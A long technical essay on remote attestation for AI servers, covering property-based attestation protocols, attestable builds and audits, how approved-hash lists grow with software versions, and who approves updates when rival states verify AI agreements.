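Sadeghi and Stüble applied the same argument to sealing, a TPM function that encrypts data so that the chip releases it only if the PCRs show a chosen configuration. A security patch changes the PCR values and can lock owners out of their files. They also worried that a software company could use sealing to stop OpenOffice from reading Word documents. If a TPM could seal data to a property instead, the files would stay readable after the patch and in any program that had the property.

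### Turning hashes into properties

Poritz and colleagues designed a way to do this with two new parties. A property certifier signs statements that a component with a particular hash has a particular property. The certifier could be the manufacturer, a testing authority, or a company that vouches for the software on its own machines. A verification proxy stands between the machine and the verifier and translates hashes into properties:

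1. The verifier sends the proxy a nonce, the identity of the machine's TPM key, and a list of the certifiers it trusts.
2. The proxy challenges the machine. The machine decides whether it is willing to show its configuration to this proxy.
3. If so, the machine returns a quote and its event log over an encrypted channel.
4. The proxy replays the log, identifies the components and looks up their certificates, using only certifiers on the verifier's list.
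5. The proxy works out which properties the machine has and sends the verifier a signed list of them.

The verifier never sees the machine's hashes. It needs to know only the properties it requires and whose signatures to accept.

Step 5 is harder than it looks, because a machine built from certified components may still lack the certified property. For instance, a server program that writes no logs may run on an operating system that records all its network traffic. The privacy protection can also fail if the verifier trusts only one software company as a certifier, because a positive answer then reveals that the machine runs only that company's software.

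The verifier also has to trust the proxy. Poritz and colleagues propose that the verifier check the proxy by ordinary binary attestation, assuming that only a few approved proxy configurations exist. The scheme therefore still depends on a short list of hashes, whether the proxy runs on a separate machine, such as a company's firewall, or in an isolated compartment of the machine being examined.

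Google's attestation service for Confidential Space works much like this proxy, so part of the 2004 design is in commercial use. But a claim such as STABLE describes an image's release status and reveals little about its behaviour.

Haldar, Chandra and Franz (2004), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, proposed observing behaviour more directly. They used a language-based virtual machine, the kind of program that runs Java code. Because the virtual machine controls the code it runs, it can check that code against a policy and report the result. They built a prototype and tried it on a peer-to-peer network protocol and a distributed computing application. Bechtold (2005), in a blog post with the same title, summed up the aim as learning whether a program behaves maliciously, regardless of which program it is.

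This virtual machine could monitor only part of an AI server's work. PyTorch passes most of its calculations to compiled libraries and to the GPU, which a Python or Java virtual machine does not control. The verifier also still needs a hash to establish that the virtual machine is genuine.

### Proving a property without showing the configuration

With a proxy, somebody still sees the machine's full configuration. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) showed how to avoid that. An issuer publishes certificates that link configurations to properties, then goes offline. The machine proves to the verifier that it holds a certificate for its current configuration, without revealing the configuration or the certificate.

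Call the configuration cs (the PCR values, encoded as a number) and the property ps. The issuer's public key consists of a modulus n and the numbers R0, R1, S and Z. The protocol goes as follows:

1. To certify that cs has property ps, the issuer picks a random prime e and a random number v. It then uses its secret key to find a number A for which Z = A^e · R0^cs · R1^ps · S^v (mod n). The certificate is the triple (A, e, v). Forging one should be infeasible without the secret key.
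2. The verifier sends a nonce. The machine's TPM picks a random number r and computes C = g^cs · h^r (mod P), where g, h and P are public. C is a commitment: r hides the value of cs, but nobody can feasibly pass C off later as a commitment to a different value. The TPM signs C together with the nonce and gives r to the machine's software.
3. The software disguises the certificate. It picks a random w and replaces A with A · S^w, and v with v − we. The equation in step 1 still holds, because the extra factors S^(we) and S^(−we) cancel out.
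4. The software sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement is that one and the same cs satisfies both the certificate equation and the commitment.
5. The verifier checks the TPM's signature on C, and then the proof.

The TPM's signature shows that C contains the machine's real configuration, and the proof shows that the issuer certified that configuration. The verifier learns that the machine has property ps.

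Chen and colleagues proved the protocol secure under standard cryptographic assumptions. They published no running times, but the design clearly requires extra work. The TPM has to compute and sign a commitment, whereas in an ordinary quote it signs the PCR values in the clear. Each certificate also covers one complete configuration, so a patch to any measured component requires a new certificate.

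Revoking a certificate is awkward too, because the verifier can't see which one the machine used. The machine has to prove that its hidden configuration, cs, differs from every configuration on a list of revoked ones. For each revoked configuration cs_j, it sends D_j = g^((cs_j − cs)·β) (mod P), where β is a random number. If cs matches cs_j, the exponent is zero and D_j equals 1, so the verifier can see the match. With the sizes that Chen and colleagues chose, each D_j is 204 bytes. A list of 1,000 revoked configurations therefore adds about 200 kilobytes to every check, plus the calculations for each entry.

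A verifier that adopted this protocol to avoid keeping a list of good hashes would thus have to consult a list of bad ones. It would also depend more on the issuer. An ordinary report shows the software versions, so the verifier can look up their known flaws. This protocol hides the versions, so the verifier can refuse a flawed one only by putting it on the revocation list.

### The list moves to the certifier

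These protocols move the list of hashes to a certifier, but they don't remove the work of judging software. If the AI stack has 47 new versions in a year, the certifier has to examine each version that machines will run, certify it, and revoke the certificate if a flaw turns up.

Moving the list does help, because one certifier can do the work for thousands of verifiers, as NVIDIA does with its GPU manifests. But a script can produce NVIDIA's hashes in seconds, whereas a property certifier has to find out how the software behaves.

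Sadeghi and Stüble described an ideal trusted component that could work out a configuration's properties by itself, but conceded that in practice this is "difficult, if not impossible". Even the film and music companies, which were keen to impose conditions on customers' PCs, could not specify those conditions formally. Sadeghi and Stüble left the evaluation of properties outside their paper's scope and suggested that trusted third parties could do it. Two years later, Chen and colleagues still listed the automatic derivation of complex properties as future research. The hard part was establishing a property, which the cryptography could then convey privately.

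The reasons the approach saw so little use are harder to document. In 2010, Lee-Thorp wrote that attempts to fix the deficiencies of attestation had "promised much and delivered little", a judgement that covered several designs besides this one. The most likely explanation is a shortage of certifiers. A certifier would have had to examine every patch to an ordinary PC without an agreed definition of trustworthy behaviour. The approach's privacy benefits probably attracted few buyers, since attestation survived mainly inside companies that already knew what their machines ran.

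### Tying a program to its source code

Recent work tries to automate parts of the certifier's job. The first problem is that people and tools mostly examine source code, but a machine reports the hash of a compiled program. A verifier can connect the two itself if it can compile the source and get identical bits, but this is seldom possible. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) studied 115 applications for confidential VMs and similar protected environments. They could reproduce the reported hash for only ten, and for three of those they needed unpublished information from the developers.

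In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, attackers exploited this gap by breaking into the company's build server and inserting code into updates for its network-management software. The source repository stayed clean, so even a perfect review of it would not have found the inserted code.

Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, compile the program inside a trusted execution environment, the general term for hardware-protected spaces such as confidential VMs. The build goes like this:

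1. The build service starts a fresh protected environment from a public image, which contains the compiler. The hardware measures the image.
2. A small observer program in that environment starts a sandbox, a confined space for running untrusted code.
3. The sandbox downloads the source code and build instructions and reports their hash to the observer. The observer accepts only one such hash, before any of the downloaded code runs.
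4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the hash of the finished program.
5. The hardware signs a certificate that contains the image's measurement, the source hash and the program's hash. The service publishes the certificate in a public log.

Build scripts can run arbitrary commands, so without the inner sandbox a malicious script could replace the recorded source hash with the hash of something harmless. Hugenroth and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a tool for verifying security protocols, and found no successful attack under their assumptions.

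The measured overhead is modest. The prototype runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves and took about 42 seconds to start. Building 11 software projects took 1 hour 34 minutes, compared with 1 hour 22 minutes on an ordinary server, an increase of about 14%. A more strongly confined sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes. The projects included the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that nobody had yet made reproducible. Developers typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build configuration.

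The verifier still needs to know the builder image's correct hash. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend that the first such image come from a reproducible build. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a system that does this. The verifier rebuilds the builder's image from public source and puts its hash on an approved list. Arko and Asad work for Confidential.ai, which develops Kettle, but they acknowledge that attestation proves "provenance and build-process integrity, not software intent". If the source code contains a back door, an attestable build will still compile it.

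*Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to the link between source and binary. Imamura considers such proofs too resource-intensive for a large build or a GPU-based audit, because the resources they need grow with the complexity of the computation.

### Tying the source code to an audit

In October 2026, Imamura added the missing step for a developer who won't show customers the source code or the finished program. An "attestable auditor" runs inside protected hardware, examines the source with automated tools, and issues a signed certificate of the results. The tools might include fuzzing (running a program on many unusual inputs), static analysis, an AI code reviewer, or a formal proof checker.

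The verifier ends up with three pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Build certificate | Hashes of the source code, the build settings and the compiled program |
| Audit certificate | Hashes of the source code and the build settings; the audit's configuration and results |
| The running machine's report | The hash of the program it loaded |

It then checks the chain:

1. It obtains the public releases of the builder and the auditor and computes their hashes.
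2. It checks the hardware signatures on both certificates and confirms that those genuine tools produced them.
3. It confirms that the source hash and the build-settings hash are the same in both certificates.
4. It confirms that the program's hash in the build certificate matches the running machine's report.

If a developer submits an audit of a different, cleaner program, step 3 fails. If the developer audits one program and runs another, step 4 fails. When every check succeeds, the verifier knows that the running program came from source code that produced those audit results, although it has seen only the source code's hash. The developer can reuse the certificates for every machine that runs the program. But if the chip's maker revokes the firmware version the hardware used to sign them, the developer has to run the build and the audit again. An ordinary build may then give a different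 hash, in which case the developer would also have to redeploy the program.

The design also works for model weights, which have no source code to compile. An auditor with a confidential GPU runs a benchmark on the weights, such as one for resistance to malicious instructions in prompts, and certifies the score together with the weights' hash. An open-source inference server hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its attestation evidence. Customers can then link the secret model they are using to a test score, which they couldn't do from successful decryption alone.

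The prototype is much smaller than the design. It checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for common security problems, inside Intel SGX. It then puts the results and the script's hash into a signed report. Imamura did not implement the build or the verifier's side of the chain, and reports no running times or costs. The prototype makes it credible that an ordinary audit tool can produce such a certificate, but it doesn't indicate how much time or money it would take to audit a program the size of PyTorch.

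Imamura acknowledges that a developer can also run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones, so a clean certificate doesn't mean that no audit ever failed. He advises relying parties to specify in advance which audit they require, which stops a developer from choosing a lenient tool.

A developer could still repeat the required audit until it passes if the tool's answers vary, as an AI reviewer's may. Suppose the reviewer misses a particular back door in 5% of runs. After 20 runs, the developer has a 64% chance of at least one clean certificate. Fixing the tool's random seed helps only a little, because the developer can add a meaningless comment to the source and try again. It would be better for the auditor to record every run publicly before it starts, so that verifiers could see the failures too.

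### Ten updates to an inference server

Suppose a company sells hospitals a medical assistant and promises that its inference server keeps no copy of the hospitals' prompts. The server's code is secret. Over about 20 months, the company adopts ten PyTorch releases, one every two months.

The hospital and the company first need to define the promise in terms that a tool can test. A server must hold a prompt in memory while it answers, and many servers also keep intermediate results to speed up later prompts with the same opening. The two parties might agree that nothing derived from a prompt may reach a disk, a log or any network connection except the reply, and that the server must clear its memory of the prompt within a minute. Imamura suggests certifying similar properties, including that a program keeps no state and that confidential inputs never flow to untrusted outputs.

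At each update, the work divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Who or what does it |
|---|---|
| Build the new container and certify the link to its source | Attestable builder |
| Trace where data from a prompt could go in the source code | Taint-analysis tool in the auditor |
| Send prompts that contain unique marker strings, then search disks, logs and network traffic for them | Test script in the auditor |
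| Check the certificates and release the decryption key | Verifier and key broker |
| Decide whether a new warning is a real leak | A reviewer |
| Revise the definition when the framework gains a relevant feature | The hospital and the company |

The first four steps can run unattended if the tools can handle the code. Clang's build time rose from 54 to 63 minutes in the Nitro prototype. If the container took as long to build, all ten attestable builds would add less than two hours of machine time in total. Hugenroth and colleagues give no comparable figure for audits.

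The hospital's policy specifies the required audit and result, plus the hashes of the approved builder and auditor, so none of the ten updates requires a new container hash. The builder and auditor hashes do change, because the builder's image includes the compiler and the auditor's includes the analysis tools. If each changed twice in 20 months, the hospital would approve four new hashes instead of ten. This is a small reduction in work, since ten approvals would have meant only one every two months. The hospital benefits more from having some evidence about behaviour with each approval.

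The last two steps in the table are not automated. For example, the sixth update might add a crash reporter that saves part of the server's memory to disk. The analysis tool would flag a path from prompts to the disk, and the company might reply that it has switched the feature off. A reviewer would then have to confirm that the setting prevents the leak and is fixed in the build settings or another measured file.

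A clean result also wouldn't rule out every leak. NVIDIA distributes libraries such as cuBLAS as compiled code, so source analysis can't follow a prompt through them, and fewer kinds of audit work on compiled code. The guest kernel and the GPU driver, which are outside the container, can read prompts too. Some leaks don't appear in the program's data flows. For example, the time a server takes to reply can reveal something about another user's prompt.

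No present tool can establish that the whole server, including these closed and external parts, never retains a prompt. Computability theory also rules out a tool that answers such questions correctly for every program. People can prove that a particular program, usually one written with the proof in mind, never retains a prompt, but the proof covers only what its specification describes and holds only if its assumptions do. Tests provide weaker evidence, because a back door that copies only prompts containing a certain rare phrase would pass the marker test unless a test prompt happened to include that phrase.

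For this promise, restricting the server may work better than analysing it. Chen and colleagues call this option "code control". A trusted monitor enforces a rule while the program runs, and the machine attests to the monitor and the rule. The guest operating system could deny the server a writable disk and any network connection except the one that carries replies. The hospital would then approve the operating system and its rules, and all ten PyTorch updates could go ahead without a new audit of where the server sends its data.

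The server could still hold one hospital's prompt in memory and reveal it in a reply to another. A separate server for each hospital would prevent that, but each server would need its own GPU capacity. Code control also suits only properties that an outside monitor can enforce, such as where data may go, so it can't ensure that the assistant's medical advice is sound.

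## Whether approved values multiply or only add up

Even if the hospital can ignore the ten PyTorch updates, it still has to recognise the operating system, the GPU driver and the GPU's firmware, which also change. The number of hashes it needs depends on how the machine reports these components. If several components share one hash, the list needs an entry for every combination of their versions. If each component has its own hash, the list needs only one entry per version. The case against approved-hash lists is strong if the entries multiply but much weaker if they only add up.

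### The two formulas

Suppose a machine has k layers of software and the verifier accepts v_i versions of layer i. If one hash covers all the layers, the verifier may need as many approved values as

v_1 × v_2 × … × v_k

If it can check each layer separately, for instance from an event log, it needs only

v_1 + v_2 + … + v_k

A new version of one layer adds one approved value if each layer's hash is checked separately, but if the layers are combined into a single hash, it adds one for every combination of the other layers' versions.

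Unmitigated Risk gives the example of a fleet with 3 firmware versions, 2 boot loaders, 4 kernels and 3 versions of the temporary startup disk. That makes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72 combinations, but only 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 separate entries. With five hardware models, the combinations rise to 360. If only the firmware differs by model, with three versions for each model, the separate entries rise to 5 × 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 24.

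Even without a log, the verifier may not need all 72 values, because a TPM has several registers. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, describe a Linux boot in which the firmware and the boot loader each have their own register, while the kernel and the startup disk share PCR 9. A verifier with a separate list for each register therefore needs 3 values for the firmware, 2 for the boot loader and 4 × 3 = 12 for the shared register, or 17 in all. The general rule is to multiply the version counts of components that share a hash and then add the results.

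The product also assumes that components load in a fixed order. If four drivers can start in any order, the same four files can give 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 different register values, though the log still contains only four hashes to look up.

A long list is not a problem in itself. At 32 bytes per SHA-256 hash, 360 values fit in less than 12 kilobytes, and a program can often calculate them. The Linux system manager systemd includes a tool, pcrlock, that reads the event log, recognises the components and generates the possible PCR values for every combination of their known versions. Pcrlock makes no prediction for a register whose value doesn't match the log.

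Multiplication becomes a problem when nobody can calculate the values, as with firmware whose measurements the vendor doesn't explain. Someone then has to boot a trusted machine in each configuration and record the result. At five minutes per boot, 72 configurations would take six hours and 360 would take 30 hours. The difference between multiplying and adding therefore matters most in practice when a component's measurements can't be calculated and it shares a register with components that change often.

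### An AI server

In an illustrative AI fleet, the verifier accepts 3 VBIOS versions, 4 drivers, 3 CUDA versions, 5 framework builds and 6 versions of the inference server. The approved list needs 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 6 = 1,080 values if each value covers a full combination, but only 21 if each version has its own entry. A fifth driver adds 270 values to the first kind of list and one to the second, and withdrawing a flawed driver removes the same number.

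Most of the 1,080 combinations would never occur, partly because some versions don't work together. Normally, a program built with any CUDA 13 version can run on an R580 driver, even if that CUDA version came out after the driver. But NVIDIA (2025) listed this compatibility as unsupported in confidential computing. In its August release notes, NVIDIA (2025) had paired CUDA 13.0 with driver 580.65.06 and left open whether a later release would lift the restriction.

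Suppose that a driver can run its own branch's CUDA version and older ones, but not newer ones. If two of the four drivers are on the oldest branch and one is on each of the two newer branches, there are 7 workable driver–CUDA pairs instead of 12. Each framework build is for a particular CUDA version, which narrows the choice further. The table assumes two builds for the oldest CUDA version, two for the middle one and one for the newest.

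| Assumption | Combinations | Separate entries |
|---|---|---|
| Every version works with every other | 1,080 | 21 |
| No driver runs a newer branch's CUDA version | 630 | 21 |
| Each framework build also needs its own CUDA version | 234 | 21 |
| The operator ships only four fixed images, on any of the three VBIOS versions | 12 | Up to 18 |

In the last row, the combined list is shorter than the list of separate entries. If the verifier checks the VBIOS separately, it needs only 4 + 3 = 7 values. The product is an upper limit, because an operator that ships four images has only four combinations to approve. NVIDIA similarly narrows the choice by naming a single data-centre driver, 580.159.03, for version 7.5 of its AI Enterprise software.

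The same thing happens over time. The operator on R580 that made about 20 changes in a year updated its driver eight times and its container twelve times. Including the versions it started with, it used nine drivers and thirteen containers, which could form 117 combinations. But if it made one change at a time across all its servers, it used only 21 of them, the original and one more after each change. Separate lists of drivers and containers would have held 22 entries in total.

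Combinations multiply when machines update independently. Ten customers who each chose their own driver and container from that year's releases could together use most of the 117 combinations. Settling the dispute therefore requires knowing who chooses the versions, as well as how many were released.

### Where NVIDIA's manifests and whole-image hashes fall

NVIDIA's GPU manifests add up rather than multiply. With three VBIOS versions and four drivers, the verifier needs seven manifests to check all twelve pairs. This works because the driver and VBIOS manifests cover different records in the GPU's report, as NVIDIA's verifier confirms. If one record depended on both the driver and the VBIOS, NVIDIA would have to publish a value for each pair.

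The GPUs with repaired memory passed with some driver releases and failed with others, so hardware and driver manifests can still depend on each other. This doesn't require a new manifest for each repaired GPU, because a manifest entry can list several acceptable values.

NVIDIA also has manifests that deliberately approve components together. For a tray of network switches, NVIDIA puts firmware for the management controller and an FPGA (a programmable chip) in one update package with one manifest. The operator has to update both to have a valid reference, unless the old and new packages contain the same FPGA firmware. If three packages each contain different versions of both, the manifests approve three pairs, whereas separate lists would accept all nine possible pairs.

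NVIDIA publishes combined PCR values with each release for the TPMs in its own systems. But its *TPM Reference Measurements* includes only registers that stay the same across machines and configurations. This keeps the list short by leaving customers to judge the variable registers.

When one hash covers a whole image, the version counts of the components inside it multiply again. In the illustrative fleet, the container holds the CUDA libraries, the framework and the server program, so there could be 3 × 5 × 6 = 90 container digests. With four VM images for the four drivers, and three VBIOS versions, the verifier would need up to 97 values, not counting NVIDIA's driver manifests. If the operator moved the container's contents into the VM image, the verifier would need up to 4 × 90 = 360 image hashes plus three values for the VBIOS. The total would reach 1,080 only if one hash also covered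 the VBIOS, but the CPU and GPU sign separate reports.

Virtual firmware can multiply the list in the same way. Arko and Asad describe a launch measurement that combines a VM's firmware, kernel, startup disk and other software in one value. Each release of their build system, Kettle, has a published value, so a verifier that uses one release on one platform has little to store. But if an operator runs four images on three clouds, and each cloud has two current firmware versions, there are six firmware versions to approve. If one measurement covers both firmware and image, the verifier needs up to 6 × 4 = 24 values. On Google's TDX machines, the launch measurement covers only the virtual firmware. If all three clouds measured firmware and image separately, the verifier would need 6 + 4 = 10 values.

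On AMD's SEV-SNP, the launch measurement also reflects configuration options and memory layout, according to Thomas and colleagues. The same image may therefore need different values for different VM sizes.

### Four ways of checking compared

According to Unmitigated Risk, the four checking methods get cheaper to operate as their assurance gets weaker. The table applies each method to the fleet with 72 combinations.

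| Method | What the verifier stores | Cost of a fifth kernel | Assurance lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Up to 72 combined values | Up to 18 new values | None about the combination, if someone tested it |
| Log with policy | 12 entries, or fewer if it uses rules | One entry, or none if a rule already covers the kernel | The verifier may accept parts that nobody tested together |
| Signed baseline | The signer's public key | None for the verifier; the signer approves new values | The verifier relies on the signer's judgement, and old signatures may remain valid |
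| Hardware identity only | The identities of known TPMs | None | All evidence about the software |

The cost ranking makes sense for a varied fleet but not for one with a few fixed images, where exact match is strict and cheap. An operator with one image can also do without the software that a log policy needs to interpret each vendor's events. Unmitigated Risk expects most organisations to mix the methods, with exact match for their most sensitive operations, log policies for managed servers, and signed baselines for fleets whose updates the security team controls.

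A signed baseline appears to require the least work because the table includes only the verifier's work. The signer may still have to produce all 72 values, and the baseline is only as trustworthy as whoever holds the signing key.

The same choice exists inside the TPM. According to openSUSE's *PCR-ORACLE(8)*, the manual for a Linux tool, an owner can lock a disk password either to particular PCR values or to an authorised policy. In *systemd-pcrlock silently ignores user requested PCRs downgrading security*, a mailing-list exchange about letting one computer boot several kernels, the developer aplanas (2025) wrote that openSUSE uses signed policies as a fallback for TPMs that lack a feature pcrlock needs, and called pcrlock "objectively better". That suggests listing the alternatives is practical for one computer, though it is weak evidence about a fleet.

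### Updating a system one part at a time

Thomas and colleagues warn that if a machine summarises its state in "one opaque value", judging whether to trust it becomes unmanageable as people update individual parts. The system they built avoids this problem for most of its running software, but not for its boot process. Their example is a computer that rewrites and filters email as it passes messages from a restricted network to a more open one.

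Thomas and colleagues use exact matching for the boot. The TPM holds the key that signs the attestation evidence and uses it only when five PCRs have the expected values. In tests, they altered each boot component in turn, and each time the key was unavailable. A legitimate update has the same effect, so the operator has to revoke the old key or let its certificate expire, then issue a new key tied to the new values.

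The alternative is a TPM key that accepts any policy signed by a particular signing key. An update then needs a new signed policy but no new TPM key, which Thomas and colleagues consider useful when PCR values change fairly often. They warn against using one signing key to authorise policies for two TPM keys with different purposes, because someone could use a policy meant for one TPM key with the other.

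Once the system is running, it checks the kernel, the access rules, the email programs and their configuration files separately. The access rules, part of a Linux feature called SELinux, stop other software from interfering with the email programs. Software that can't interfere needs no entry on the list, so the sum has fewer terms.

PRIMA had tried something similar, but Lee-Thorp judged that PRIMA added as much for the verifier to check as it removed. Here, the rules can't change after boot, and the verifier can check them by their hash. But someone still has to establish that the rules isolate the email programs, and repeat that work whenever the rules change.

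Running the checks every 15 seconds reduced the number of messages processed by 1.3%. One full check took 5.48 seconds on average, with about 92% of that time spent on the kernel. These results show that checking parts separately need not slow a machine much, but Thomas and colleagues did not measure how much work it would take to maintain the approved values over a year of updates.

They also sketch a version for AMD's confidential VMs but did not build it. Each VM would create new keys when it starts, so nobody would have to replace a long-lived TPM key after an update. The verifier would still have to recognise the new launch measurement.

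### What separate entries miss

In 2004, Sailer and colleagues tested each log entry independently against a list of trusted values. This keeps the list short, but the verifier accepts every combination of approved parts, including combinations nobody has tried. They noted that more sophisticated methods could relate several measurements to one another.

Some approved parts work badly together. In its compatibility matrix, NVIDIA warns against using version 1.6.0 of its Hopper server firmware with Protected PCIe, a mode that gives one VM all eight GPUs in a server. The combination can make a GPU disappear from the server's internal connection during boot. NVIDIA recommends firmware 1.7.0 for that mode. This is a reliability fault, but a similar mismatch could expose data.

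Suppose version 5 of an inference server stops erasing prompts from memory because version 4 of the framework now does it. The two new releases are safe together, and so are the two old ones. But if someone runs the new server on the old framework, neither erases the prompts. A verifier that checks the two versions separately would accept that machine.

The verifier can add a rule that server version 5 requires framework version 4 or later. Each known problem then needs only one rule, so the list stays manageable. Finding the problems takes more work, because the illustrative fleet has 21 entries but 173 pairs of versions from different layers, and a fifth driver would add 17 more pairs. Testing every pair would still miss a fault that occurs only when three particular versions run together. An operator with four fixed images can test just those four.

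A combined hash prevents untested combinations only if someone tests each combination before approving it. If a tool generates all 72 values from the 12 approved parts, the list of 72 accepts the same combinations as the 12 separate entries.

A verifier can match a log entry whose meaning is undocumented, but it can't safely replace the hash with a rule, such as a minimum version. The entry may also depend on more than one component, in which case its approved values can multiply. According to the IETF wiki, one of the five measurements in a manifest for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card is undocumented, and the wiki's interpretation of it is an inference from another product's documentation.

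The sum can be large too. Manifests and container digests need one entry per version, but the Linux log on a PC recorded individual files. If a PC loads 500 files and each has ten acceptable versions, the verifier needs 5,000 entries. That is far fewer than the 10^500 possible combinations, but someone still has to obtain and judge each entry. Sailer's group had already replaced the product with a sum this way in 2004, and the lists still proved too much work.

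So separate checking can't be the whole reason to expect better results on AI servers. A more important difference is that an AI operator can bundle thousands of files into a few images. In principle, the file versions multiply again, because each combination produces a different image hash, but the list stays short because the operator ships few of those combinations.

Someone also has to keep each entry current, and the total work depends on how many people duplicate it. *TrustMee* (2026) discusses a design by Ott and colleagues in which attesters send reports in a common format and the verifier compares them with signed reference values. *TrustMee* objects that this moves the upkeep from one verifier to many attesters, each of which needs complete, current values for all its components. If 100 operators each maintained the same 21 entries, they would have 2,100 entries to keep current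 instead of the 21 in a shared list.

*TrustMee* proposes sending the code that interprets each kind of evidence along with the evidence. Verifiers would then not have to maintain code for every hardware format, but somebody would still have to decide which software versions to accept.

### What data would settle the question

The 72 combinations come from a worked example, and Thomas and colleagues tested one prototype. A study of real fleets would need to record every component's hash, along with any combined value, at each attestation for at least a year. It could then compare the number of combinations machines used with the number of component versions. If a fleet used 25 combinations of 22 versions, that would suggest AI servers are uniform enough for approved-hash lists to work, while several hundred combinations would suggest the PC problem has returned.

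The study would also have to sort the failures of healthy machines by cause. A missing manifest leaves out values that the list would need even if approved values only added up, and a fault like the index 9 mismatch has no known link to the number of versions. A failure would be evidence that multiplication was the problem only if the machine's parts were each approved but their combination was not listed. The study would need to measure staff hours too, since a script might approve 200 combinations in less time than an engineer needs to judge one driver.

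The choice of fleets could decide the result. A service that runs one fixed model would almost certainly show few combinations, so the study would also need a research cluster and a verifier that accepts machines from several independent operators. Google's attestation service already receives event logs from Confidential Space, but those machines all use Google's operating-system images, so their logs would be little help in studying what happens when each operator builds its own image.

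## Who approves new releases when the parties are rivals

A company that rents a confidential VM can usually trust NVIDIA or Google to vouch for a new release. But suppose two AI companies or two states, A and B, agree not to train models above a certain size, and each uses attestation to check the other's servers. If they approve a software publisher's signing key, the publisher can approve its own releases and the list stays short. B may not trust that publisher, though, especially if it operates in A's country or is A itself.

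In ordinary operation, the server's owner and the verifier both want security holes closed. But under an agreement, an owner who wants to cheat may prefer a hole to stay open, because the owner can use it to disable the monitoring software after boot while every hash still matches. Leaving an old release on the approved list then helps a cheating owner as well as thieves.

### What the proposals say about approved software

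*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance by itself. One uses security features inside the AI chips, two use monitoring devices outside them, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviewees and intelligence agencies. Approved software matters most for the layer inside the chips, where secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software and that software records what the chip does.

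The hardware vendor normally approves new releases. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the parties distrust the vendor, revoking its keys might transfer that authority to the verifier. This would protect B, the verifier, from the vendor, but B would then decide when A may patch its own servers.

The paper also considers where the first reference values would come from. A and B could emulate a correct boot together in a confidential-computing environment, which would give them the hashes without showing B any of A's private code. The paper lists patches as a remedy for vulnerabilities, but it does not explain who would approve a patch, how quickly, or when the old values would no longer be accepted.

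*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to check where AI chips are, whether known chips are performing a large training run, and whether a developer's model evaluations are authentic. For evaluations, it suggests protected environments that run only "mutually approved code". A verifier could also compare the hash of a model's code and weights during testing with the hash in deployment. This comparison needs no approved list because both hashes come from the same developer, but any change to the code or weights after testing breaks the match.

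Scher and Thiergart observe that developers often change models between outside testing and release. They discuss audit trails that could show a new version differs only slightly from the tested one. They also acknowledge that specifying the approved code gets complicated when evaluators need to fine-tune a model or look inside it. Their survey excludes collective decision-making, so it does not address how rivals would approve the next version.

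Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to practical use. In the entries on attestation and signed firmware, Ansari discusses attacks on the hardware but not the upkeep of reference values. The entry closest to that topic covers training runs that start only when several parties have signed. Nobody has built a prototype, and Ansari lists as an open question what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. The same question would arise for every update that needs a rival's signature.

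The omission is understandable because these works mostly ask whether the hardware could be secure enough at all. But the problem will arise before the hardware is perfect. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) applies attestation to public grants, a much less adversarial case, and says that even there the evidence depends partly on the freshness of the reference manifest.

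Proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs) do address upkeep. In these designs, a tamper-protected processor beside the AI chip checks that the chip follows agreed rules. Because the rules will need updating as AI develops, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses in an appendix how rival states could approve each firmware release. The appendix is about a security processor's firmware, but most of its reasoning also applies to an entire AI stack.

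### Accepting the vendor's signature

The simplest rule is to approve the vendor's key and accept whatever it signs. Fixes arrive without delay, and the vendor knows the code best. NVIDIA's manifests already work this way for GPU firmware. If A and B buy the same chips, a deliberate flaw would also endanger the vendor's other customers, which gives the vendor some reason not to add one.

The rule fails when B thinks the vendor answers to A. A government could order a company to sign a special build for a few servers. *Move fast, make shit*, by a Google engineer, argues that signing makes one-off builds stand out. That helps only if somebody can compare the build on those servers with everyone else's.

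The version that everyone receives could also contain a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think such weaknesses would be harder to hide if rivals designed the system together and had to justify every choice.

Rivals who can't work together could each supply a component. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two security processors, one from each bloc, that locks down if their outputs differ. Neither bloc then has to trust the other's processor, although both still have to trust the enclosure and whatever compares the outputs. Updates would be awkward, because if one bloc fixes a bug before the other does, the processors may disagree in the situations the bug affects, and the device would lock.

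### Freezing an agreed version

A and B could instead agree on one version and refuse all others. They can spend months auditing it, and neither has to worry about what might be hidden in the next release. This works best for small programs. Baker and colleagues point out that an operating system built only for verification could omit many drivers and the graphical interface. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with millions in Linux. Such small programs are also better candidates for formal proof.

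Freezing a full AI stack would soon become dangerous. Baker and colleagues cite more than 1,000 vulnerabilities found in Linux in recent years, and Intel's count of 55 found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and root-of-trust technologies. Any flaw in the frozen code would stay unpatched until the parties renegotiated, and whichever party found it first could exploit it in the meantime.

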